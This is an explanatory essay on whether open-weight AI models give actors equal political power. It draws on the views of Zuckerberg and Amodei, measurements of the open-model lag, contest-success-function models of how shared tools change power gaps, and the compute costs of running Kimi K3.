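# Does equal access to open AI models give equal political power?

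## Open weights and the claim that they spread power

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output comes close to what its developers want. The largest models now have about a trillion weights. Anyone who has the file, and computers with enough memory to hold it, can run the model.

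Most developers of the strongest models keep this file to themselves. Customers of such a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor what they do, refuse some requests and block some people. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Many people use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably, but an open-weight release can include less than the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data required by that definition. Users can fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on data they choose, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

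A model is trained before its release, but running it, which is called inference, uses computing power, or compute, every time. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and a chip has to do some work for every token. In a statement that the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that they cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". Much of the dispute about open weights and power is about this need for compute.

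A village school and a defence ministry can hold identical copies of an open-weight model. Whether this gives them equal political power depends on how power is defined. Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance. On Stead and Hobbs's definition, a person can become far more capable without becoming more powerful if the people who resist have gained as much. It helps to distinguish what each actor can do from the power gap, which is the ratio between two actors' power and stays the same when a tool doubles the power of both.

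### The case for publishing the weights

The best-known advocate of open weights is Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In July 2024 he published a letter alongside a new generation of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. In a passage that TIME quoted, he wrote that open release would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also doubted that keeping models closed would keep the technology from hostile states, arguing that most technology companies could not stop China from stealing their weights. He thought a world of closed models would probably leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses went without them.

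Two years later Zuckerberg extended this into a general theory of safety. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he argues that safety rests on a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another. They can keep doing so if everybody has "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human ability. If only one person or company had it, that party would win in court, business and computer security regardless of the merits. On this view, the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves.

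Zuckerberg argues less for open weights in the essay than he did in the 2024 letter. Most of the access he promises is to a service, a free or cheap personal agent that runs on Meta's computers. Meta had by then pulled back from open release, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an interface. Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some open source models soon".

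Other companies had taken up the cause a few weeks before, when reports suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. An open letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opposed restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded the letter and counts 235 companies among its signatories, including the chipmaker Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argued that outsiders cannot see how a closed model fails, and that reliance on a few such models creates single points of failure and "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". This worry is mainly about suppliers and their customers, and less about what a citizen can do against a government.

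Scott Alexander makes the citizen's version of the argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that if AI becomes the linchpin of the future, open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Yeomen farmed their own land, while serfs worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. In Alexander's view, an AI is truly the user's property only if its weights are open, since a company lets people use a closed model for the time being and under its own rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can host an open-weight model privately, send no data back to its maker, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw.

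In 2016, before people understood how much depends on compute, Alexander worried that openness would let anyone become their own frontier laboratory (a developer of the most capable models). Alexander, who takes no side on whether open weights should remain legal, now notes in a footnote that the holder of an open-weight model can use it but not improve upon it. Such users therefore stay independent only as long as somebody with a large computing budget keeps publishing weights worth having.

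### The reply: power moves to whoever has the chips

On 15 August 2026, five days after Zuckerberg's essay, Amodei answered the view that wide distribution keeps AI in check. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he conceded that AI structurally tends to concentrate power. He attributed this to scaling laws, the observed pattern that models get better as developers use more resources to build them. In this account, open-weight models help a little, but they mostly shift the concentration of power to those with the most computing capacity and chips.

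When a good model is secret, its owner has an advantage because others can't use it. Publishing the model removes the advantage of secrecy. But the model still needs chips to run, and an actor with ten thousand times as many chips can run ten thousand times as many copies, or let each copy work on a problem for much longer. Amodei's claim depends on how much advantage this extra computation gives, which is an empirical question.

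Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concluded that institutions have to do what distributing models cannot. Courts can decentralise power, for example, and rules can constrain the leading AI companies while leaving room for open weights. In the July statement, he had already agreed with the open letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. His greatest fear in that statement was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He called it irrelevant whether anyone publishes those models, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and handed straight to an army and a security ministry.

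Both camps have money at stake. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg attributed Meta's commitment to openness partly to its long struggle with Apple, whose control of the iPhone limits what Meta can build, and said that an industry built around Llama would be good for Meta. He also suggested that closed developers warn of danger because they sell access. Anthropic does sell access, and it stands to lose if open models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the price. In that case, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the model itself becomes a commodity and the leading laboratories' profit margins collapse. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been the aim and Anthropic has never advocated one.

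The interests behind the open letter get less attention. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft all backed the letter. Free models need chips just as paid ones do, so these companies can earn money from them no matter who trained them. If Amodei is right about who gains power from open weights, some of the letter's most prominent supporters stand to gain it. But OpenAI, whose main business is closed models, also signed, so commercial interest does not predict every company's position.

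### The inequality in Zuckerberg's own safety argument

One objection to open weights is that criminals and terrorists can download them as easily as anyone else. Zuckerberg answered in 2024 that large actors would police small ones, because if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less. He makes the point more strongly in his 2026 essay. Defenders, by which he chiefly means law enforcement and the military, will, he says, have "more compute to generate significantly more intelligence from the same models", and sometimes better models as well.

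Zuckerberg and Amodei both hold that the same weights are more useful to whoever has more chips. Zuckerberg relies on that advantage to keep the public safe, while Amodei objects that it concentrates power. The advantage works the same way against an opposition newspaper as against a ransomware gang. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME in 2024 that not all large actors are benevolent, and that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to keep themselves in power.

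Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, objected that an attacker needs to get lucky only once, while a defender needs to get lucky every time. A virus can kill within days, he argued, while getting a treatment to people can take years. Amodei makes a similar case about biology. If they are right, superior compute does not reliably protect anyone, and open weights do give weak actors real, though destructive, power. It is hard to fully accept both Miotti's objection and Chaudhry's, since Miotti's assumes that the side with more compute may lose and Chaudhry's assumes that it will win. But Zuckerberg's position is harder to defend, because the theory in the essay requires well-equipped authorities to beat small criminals and ordinary people to hold their own against well-equipped authorities and companies. He needs to explain why the two contests would turn out differently.

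In his essay, Zuckerberg appeals to liberal-democratic limits on government and promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user's agent knows. He also calls on the leading laboratories and cloud companies to build enough compute for the large majority of machine intelligence to serve people's individual goals. That would directly address the imbalance, but it depends on who gets computing time, which publishing weights does not change. Two of his other proposals would work against this goal. Users who want more compute than the free service provides would bid for it in an auction, and laboratories would give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could secure critical systems before the public had the same capability.

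### Three sources of unequal advantage

Stead and Hobbs offer a way to sort these claims by distinguishing three mechanisms through which AI could disproportionately empower one or a few actors.

Asymmetric software access means that only some actors can use the most advanced models. It can develop gradually, as one laboratory or country extends a lead, quickly, if self-improving AI pulls one developer ahead, or suddenly, if someone steals or seizes a system. Asymmetric hardware and infrastructure access concerns the chips and data centres that models need to run. Examples include the market shares of Nvidia and the cloud companies, and the position of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. The remaining mechanism, asymmetric advantage from AI, arises when an actor combines a model with something else it already has. Stead and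 Hobbs give the examples of a government that adds AI to its security apparatus to repress its citizens, and a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all the economic benefit because of the structure of the market.

Open weights widen access only to software. This matters for the argument about power because, as the developer example shows, nearly everyone can have access to a model while the gains from it remain extremely concentrated. Open models may also ease the hardware problem somewhat by driving down prices. For a simulated cyberattack that ran to 100 million tokens, AISI put the cost at about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Cheaper inference lets people do some things they could not afford before, but an actor with a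 thousand times the budget pays the same low prices and can buy a thousand times as much.

### How equal access to the models is

Even access to software is only roughly equal, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best closed model performed as well as the best open one does now.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability, using an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering 2023 to 2025. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.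 The test is lenient because it treats an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of statistical re-runs of the scores. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

The newest figures are close to these. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared public models on another combined index on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until another strong open release shortens them, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Much of people's access to near-frontier weights therefore depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish them.

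Mozilla's analysts instead compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. They estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Because the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months, the best closed model's horizon is about 74 per cent longer than the best open one's (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). This percentage shows the disadvantage more clearly than the lag in months.

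Most estimates of the lag are larger for cyber skills, which bear more directly on who can coerce whom. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched closed models released 4 months earlier on short tasks, and one released 7 months earlier on long simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Open models of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a similar lag of about 7 months in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

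The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *how far behind are open models*, from the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Three to eight months is a fair range for 2026, with no clear trend, since the gap widened on Epoch's general measure but narrowed on AISI's cyber measure. A delay of this size hardly matters for most everyday uses, but it may matter a great deal in a contest. Zuckerberg's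 essay describes even a two-month lead as incredibly valuable to an AI company.

Open models also differ in their licences. Epoch lists Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 as unrestricted, but Google's Gemma 4 and the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking have limits on use, and some older models excluded commercial use altogether. Critics of Llama complained about such terms in 2024. These restrictions constrain businesses that expect to face consequences for a breach, but do little to stop a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, because a developer cannot take back downloaded weights.

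All these comparisons also count time only from when outsiders can test a closed model. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch warns that leading companies do not always release their best ones. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it was the first that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from beginning to end by itself. Anthropic chose who could use it for about five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong capabilities of the same kind.

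## When a tool shared by everyone changes who is stronger

Even if the lag disappeared and everyone had the same model, the weaker side in a dispute could gain or lose from it, depending on how resources turn into results. Economists who study wars, lawsuits, elections and lobbying describe this relationship with a contest success function, a formula that takes what each rival puts in and gives each one's chance of winning. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) compares it to a production function, which turns labour and machinery into goods, except that in a contest more effort by one rival lowers the other's chance. The worked examples below use round numbers to show how the formulas behave, not to estimate the strength of any real government, company or group.

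### Giving both sides the same multiplier

The most widely used formula is one that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. If R1 and R2 are the resources of the two sides, side 1 wins with probability

p1 = R1^m / (R1^m + R2^m)

The exponent m measures how strongly resources affect who wins. At m = 1, a side with ten times the resources of its opponent wins ten contests out of eleven on average. The larger side's chance of winning falls towards one half as m approaches zero and rises towards certainty as m increases.

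If both sides get a tool that multiplies their resources by A, every term in the formula gains the same factor, A^m, which cancels out. Both sides can do more, but their chances stay the same. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) contains a similar result for computer security. In its model, software vulnerabilities arrive in a queue and defenders repair them. If AI speeds up both arrivals and repairs fourfold, the long-run backlog stays the same size, but it grows substantially if only the attackers use AI.

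The cancelling depends on the formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that success may depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. With the multiplier A included, his alternative is

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−kA(R1 − R2)))

where k sets how much a given difference matters. If k(R1 − R2) = 1, the stronger side wins with probability 0.73 when A = 1 and 0.95 when A = 3. The weaker side has the same tool and has tripled its resources too, yet its chance has fallen from 27 per cent to 5 per cent.

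Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both the ratio form and the difference form from lists of basic properties. *New contest success functions* (2014) identifies the property that separates them. The ratio form is scale invariant, so each side's chance of winning stays the same when both sides' efforts are multiplied by the same number, while the difference form is translation invariant, so the chances stay the same when the same amount is added to both efforts.

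Giving everyone the same AI can mean adding an equal amount to what each actor has or multiplying what each has by the same factor. If two actors have 100 and 10 units and each receives 100 more, the ratio between them falls from 10:1 to 1.8:1. If a tool doubles what each has, the ratio stays at 10:1. Open weights are closer to a multiplier, since they do more for whoever has more chips to run them on. A free service that gave every person the same computing allowance would be closer to an equal addition.

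Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited idealised battles, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. In that form, a side that puts in nothing loses everything to any opponent who puts in something. He thought the difference form suited conflicts in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. In such conflicts a side that puts in nothing can still keep something, because the winner has to spend effort finding and seizing the spoils.

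Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, tested the ratio and difference forms on the numbers of soldiers in 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe. The ratio form fitted better, with m at about 0.70, though it predicted only 68 per cent of the results correctly, against 65 per cent for the difference form. For 188 engagements of the Second World War, where the data allowed only the ratio form, m was about 3.42. On these estimates, a side twice as strong as its enemy won 62 per cent of the time in the seventeenth century and 91 per cent in the 1940s. Part of the contrast may come from the data, which record headcounts for the earlier battles and a measure of combat power for the later ones. The data also leave out cases in which the weaker side gave in without a battle, which the ratio form cannot explain.

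Political contests also differ from battles in that extra effort by the leading side can make the trailing side's effort more effective. In Tullock's formula, it always makes the trailing side's effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, argue that this is a feature of the algebra and need not be true of the world. When one politician outspends another, media outlets and donors who hope for contracts or favours from the winner will support the leader, so the challenger's money buys less. But outlets that depend on their audience for income have a reason to scrutinise the leader, which makes the challenger's money buy more. The same AI tool could therefore help an incumbent in one country and a challenger in another.

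### Old resources and the inputs that AI multiplies

A language model multiplies the usefulness of only those resources that people can combine with it. Applying a single multiplier to everything an actor owns is therefore unrealistic, since a barracks or an oil field would not become ten times as useful. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) names compute, engineering capacity and expertise as the inputs that limit users once the weights are public.

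A slightly richer model separates the two kinds of resource. Let an actor's power be

R = L + A·C

where L stands for the old resources that work without AI, C for the complementary inputs that make AI useful (compute, data, integration capacity and enforcers), and A for how good the shared model is. The power gap between two actors is then (L1 + A·C1) / (L2 + A·C2). When A is zero, this is L1/L2, the old gap. As A grows, the old resources matter less and less, and the gap moves steadily towards C1/C2. It never leaves the range between those two numbers, because it is a weighted average of them, with weights L2 and A·C2.

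In the first example below, the stronger actor has ten times the old resources and a thousand times the complementary inputs. In the second, it has a hundred times the old resources but only ten times the complementary inputs.

| Quality of the shared model (A) | Gap when L is 1,000 to 100 and C is 10,000 to 10 | Gap when L is 1,000 to 10 and C is 500 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 10:1 | 100:1 |
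| 0.1 | 20:1 | 70:1 |
| 1 | 100:1 | 25:1 |
| 10 | 505:1 | 12:1 |
| Limit as A grows | 1,000:1 | 10:1 |

Both actors have the same weights in every row. The weights widen the gap in power in one case and narrow it in the other, depending only on whether the complementary inputs are distributed more equally or less equally than the old sources of power. Any argument that open weights make power more equal therefore depends on how chips, records, staff and police are distributed, whether or not its author mentions them.

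The effect of publishing weights also depends on who would have the model otherwise. Take the widening example with A = 1. If only the stronger actor has the model, the gap is 110:1, and publishing the weights reduces it to 100:1. The weaker actor is better off with the weights than without them, but still much worse off than before AI existed, when the gap was 10:1. So the claims that open weights help the weak and that AI concentrates power can both be true of the same two actors. Access matters far more in the narrowing example, where shutting out the weaker actor would make the gap 150:1 instead of 25:1.

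But if the stronger actor could not have built or bought such a model, as might be true of a security ministry in a poor dictatorship, publishing it widens the gap from 10:1 to 100:1. Chaudhry worried about this case with Llama.

The model leaves out some advantages of stronger actors. It gives both sides the same A, but an actor with a better private AI model has a higher A, and the gap then tends towards (A1·C1)/(A2·C2). It also treats C as fixed, although a rich actor can turn old resources into new ones by buying chips and hiring engineers. If everyone could do this at the same price and in proportion to their wealth, C1/C2 would drift towards L1/L2 and AI would leave the old gap roughly unchanged.

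A falling ratio does not help the weaker side in every kind of contest, either. In Hirshleifer's difference form, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two sides' resources. In the narrowing example, the stronger actor's lead grows from 990 units to 1,440 as A goes from 0 to 1, so it would be more likely to win than before, even though the ratio has fallen to a quarter of what it was. In this form, a better shared model always favours whoever has more complementary inputs, however the old resources were divided.

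### Diminishing returns

Having 10,000 times the computing power does not necessarily produce 10,000 times the useful results. If results grow in proportion to computing power raised to an exponent of 0.3, for example, a 10,000:1 gap in computing power becomes a gap of about 16:1 in results (10,000^0.3 ≈ 15.8). The real exponent varies with the task.

Sharp and colleagues give a reason to expect diminishing returns from running more copies of the same AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. Very similar copies produce overlapping work, so each new one adds less. They also cite research in which adding agents helped more on harder tasks and a varied team did better than a larger uniform one. An actor with good engineers can build that variety from the same model weights, so skill as well as money affects how quickly returns diminish.

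If the contest is decisive, diminishing returns protect the weaker side less than 16:1 suggests. In Tullock's formula, the odds of winning are the ratio of results raised to the power m, so m multiplies the exponent for diminishing returns. With Hwang's estimate of m for the seventeenth century, 0.70, a 16:1 gap in results gives odds of about 7:1, and the weaker side wins one contest in eight. With the estimate for the Second World War, 3.42, the odds are more than 10,000:1, as if returns had not diminished at all. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 rich-rewarding, such as conventional war, and those with an exponent below 1 poor-rewarding, such as guerrilla war. Small differences in AI output should therefore matter most where a slight lead is enough to win everything.

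### Having enough to defend or deter

Many weak actors can get what they want without defeating a stronger opponent. A small state wants its neighbour to stay out, and a tenant wants to remain in the flat. Their success may depend mostly on whether their resources reach some threshold, and the power gap can be a poor indicator of that.

In the widening example, AI raises the weaker actor's power from 100 to 200 when A = 10, while the gap grows from 10:1 to 505:1. If a competent defence takes 150 units, the weaker actor can now defend itself, which it couldn't do without AI, even though it is much further behind. This holds as long as the threshold stays fixed. Answering a legal claim may take a certain amount of competent work, no matter how rich the other side is. But if the rich side can use its own AI to file a hundred claims, the threshold rises with its resources, and the ratio matters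 again.

To deter an attack, a defender must make the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Whether the defender can do this depends on the value of the prize as well as the attacker's wealth. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* examines two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A low level of arms is enough to keep the peace when defence has a large advantage, but when attack has a moderate advantage, states need heavy arms to deter each other, and the wars that do break out are large. How much a poor actor can achieve with a little AI therefore depends on how difficult attacking is.

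Thresholds can also hold back the strong, and a shared tool can remove them. Jia and colleagues describe a version of Tullock's formula that allows for a draw, in which neither side can force a win:

p1 = R1 / (s + R1 + R2)

A draw becomes more likely as s increases. If s = 100 and the two sides have resources of 10 and 1, the stronger side wins 9 per cent of the time, the weaker side wins 1 per cent, and about 90 per cent of contests end in a draw. If a tool then multiplies both sides' resources by 100, the ratio between them stays at 10:1, but the stronger side wins 83 per cent of the time and draws fall to 8 per cent. The weaker side's chance of winning also rises, from 1 to 8 per cent, but that is little comfort to someone who wants a draw, such as a person who has lived undisturbed because the authorities lacked the staff to bother with everyone.

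### The paradox of power

So far we have assumed that each side puts a fixed amount into the contest, but in practice rivals choose how to divide their resources between fighting and other things. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argued that poorer contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle, and often improve their position relative to richer ones as a result. He used this to explain why politics so often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

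In a simple version, two sides have 1,000 and 100 units of resources, and each divides them between production and fighting. They pool what they produce and split it in proportion to the units each puts into fighting (m = 1). The poorer side does best to put all 100 units into fighting, because it would keep only part of anything it produced, while fighting gets it a larger share of what its rival produces. The richer side loses more by neglecting production, so its best reply is to put about 232 units into fighting. It ends up with 2.3 times the poorer side's income, although it started with ten times the resources.

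The result weakens as contests become more decisive. With m = 3 in the same example, the richer side's income is about 10 times the poorer side's, and with m = 4 it is about 15 times. Hirshleifer likewise found that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when decisiveness is high enough. A shared tool would take away the poorer side's advantage if it made the effect of resources more certain without changing their ratio, for instance by removing the mistakes and delays that now let weak opponents succeed.

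The argument also assumes that the poorer side is united and values the prize as much as the richer side does. Citizens facing a ministry usually have to organise first, and each may hope that others will do the work. A side that cares less may not fight at all. In an example from Hirshleifer's 1989 paper, which uses the difference form, the prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The first player commits about 66 units, while the second commits none and keeps 7 per cent of the prize. So the paradox of power is most believable when a small, organised group is defending something vital against an opponent with other priorities.

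### When both sides invest more in attack and defence

Work on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of carrying out attacks and of stopping them, makes the threshold argument more precise. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens to this balance when both sides increase their investment together. They had AI in mind, since better software and cheap robots in effect let each side find more vulnerabilities and deploy more weapons.

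One model of cyberattacks starts with a fixed number of flaws in the defender's software, say 100. Attacker and defender search at random, and each unit of effort finds one flaw. The attacker can exploit any flaw that it has found and the defender has not. If both put in 10 units, the attacker expects to end up with 9 usable flaws, because the defender has probably missed nearly all of the attacker's 10. At 50 units each, the attacker expects 25, at 90 it expects 9 again, and at 100 it expects none. Equal increases in investment therefore help the attacker at first, because the defence still has many gaps to exploit, and later help the defender, as it fills those gaps.

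Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A defender with few troops has to spread them along a border, while the attacker can concentrate its troops at one point. With enough troops, the defender can hold every point in strength and benefit from the natural advantage of being in position, which a common rule of thumb puts at 3 to 1. France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of cost, and Germany used the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

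Their cyber model also applies to unequal opponents. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker puts in enough effort to find all of them while the defender finds and fixes only 10. The attacker then has 90 flaws it can use. If a shared tool multiplies both sides' efforts by 5, the defender fixes 50 and the attacker has only 50 left, because there are no new flaws for it to find. If the tool multiplies their efforts by 10, the defender fixes all 100. The attacker has ten times the defender's resources throughout, yet a good enough shared tool makes the defender safe. This is the strongest argument for Zuckerberg's hope that the same AI for everybody would let ordinary people hold their own against powerful institutions.

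An eventual advantage for defence requires a limited number of gaps that the defender can close. Garfinkel and Dafoe say missile defence is probably an exception. If each interceptor stops its target 80 per cent of the time and every missile that gets past hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. It is doubtful that a defender could use enough interceptors to stop every missile, because they would get in one another's way. For drone swarms, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider an eventual advantage for defence plausible but far from certain. It is hard to see what closing every gap would mean in a propaganda campaign or a police raid.

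Even in software, the model rests on the assumptions that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. In practice, the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers create them. If the two sides' discoveries overlap, the defender benefits, because it can fix the flaws that both sides find. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than human searchers do. If so, an attacker and a defender running the same open weights should overlap more than two running different models. That would give the defender an advantage from shared weights that doesn't depend on who owns more chips.

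Others doubt that defenders will reach the safe region. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favourable result depends on defenders investing, and that many organisations are slow to adopt new technology. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds that investment can become less effective, because in its model an attacker's AI can degrade the defences already in place. The more the defender has deployed, the more there is to degrade, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by adding more defences.

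*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found a more balanced result in competitions where AI agents attacked and defended the same systems under the same conditions. When a defence counted as successful only if the services kept running, the defenders' success rate showed no statistically significant difference from the attackers' rate of breaking in. This is evidence against an inevitable advantage for attackers, but the competitions left out the slow approvals and incompatible software that delay repairs in real organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats AI's overall effect on the balance between attack and defence as an open question, and cites a study that found attack currently favoured in biology.

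### Courts, legitimacy and allies

All these formulas leave out much of what keeps the strong from taking what they want, including law. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that checks and balances, rule by law and other features of modern states partly serve to restrain conflict. They also show how to add a court to the ratio form by giving one side's evidence more weight than the other's. If a court that is good at finding the truth gives the honest side's effort a weight of 0.9 and the dishonest side's 0.1, then at m = 1 the honest side has an even chance against an opponent who puts in nine times as much effort. Losing that court would hurt the honest side more than most changes in the quality of its AI.

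Another omission is legitimacy. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes physical power, which rests on force or the threat of it, from authoritative power, which exists where people accept an actor's right to rule under recognised institutions and law. Extra chips let an actor do more, but people may obey a government with few chips more readily than one with many.

The formulas also compare two actors in isolation, but real actors have allies. At the 25:1 gap in the narrowing example, 25 actors as strong as the weaker one could match the stronger one if they pooled their resources without loss. An actor that pulls ahead can even provoke others to combine against it. Hwang modelled capitalists, workers, landlords and peasants, who share some interests and conflict on others, and found that the politically strongest class can end up worse off because the others combine to exclude it. Hwang's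 historical example is nineteenth-century Germany, where an unusually strong and well-organised working class was outside the ruling coalition.

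## What more computing power gets out of the same weights

Extra computing power helps some kinds of work much more than others. A ministry with ten times as many chips as a newspaper can use the same model to read ten times as many documents, but it may get only a slightly better answer to a difficult legal question. This difference comes from how a downloaded model runs.

Kimi K3 is a good example because it is one of the strongest open-weight models and several companies have measured what it takes to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts K3 at 57 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, against 60 for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring closed model at the time.

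### From a downloaded file to a running model

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Most take up four bits (half a byte) each. If all of them did, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, but some take up more, and the cloud company Spheron gives the actual size as about 1.56 terabytes.

A model runs at a useful speed only if all of it fits in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, have 2,304 gigabytes in total, which is enough for the model's file and leaves about 743 gigabytes for the text users are working on. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes, 25 gigabytes too few for the file. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a widely used program for running models, lists a minimum of 16 B200s. A home computer's graphics card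 with 32 gigabytes would hold about a fiftieth of the file.

Moonshot's K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. Most of its layers consist of 896 separate blocks, called experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. Each token therefore uses about 104 billion parameters. Each parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 208 billion operations. A modern AI chip performs thousands of trillions of operations per second, so it could process many thousands of tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit.

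A single user gets far fewer tokens a second. For every token, the chips have to fetch at least 52 gigabytes of active parameters from memory and then pass partial results to one another. The model also has to finish each token before it starts the next. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware, measured 101 tokens a second for one user on a server with eight B300 chips. That is about 75 words a second, much faster than anyone reads.

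When many people use the server at once, the chips can fetch parameters from memory and apply them to several users' tokens together. With 64 simultaneous requests, Openzeka's server generated about 27 tokens a second for each request and 1,759 in total. That total is 17 times what it generated for a single user. The test used prompts and answers of about 128 tokens, so these numbers would be lower for long documents.

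### Why a private copy is expensive for one person

Sharing a server greatly lowers the cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) lists a retail rent of $3.00 per chip per hour, or $24 an hour for the server and about $210,000 a year. At Openzeka's speeds, someone who rents the server alone and keeps it running constantly pays about $66 per million tokens written. With 64 requests at a time, the cost falls to about $3.80.

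Moonshot AI's announcement post, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists the price of the company's own service as $15 per million tokens written, plus $3 per million tokens of new text for the model to read. Speculative decoding narrows the difference between this price and the cost of running a private copy. A small model drafts several tokens ahead and K3 checks them all in one step. This raised Openzeka's single-user speed to 188 tokens a second and would lower a lone user's cost to about $35, which is still more than twice the price of the service.

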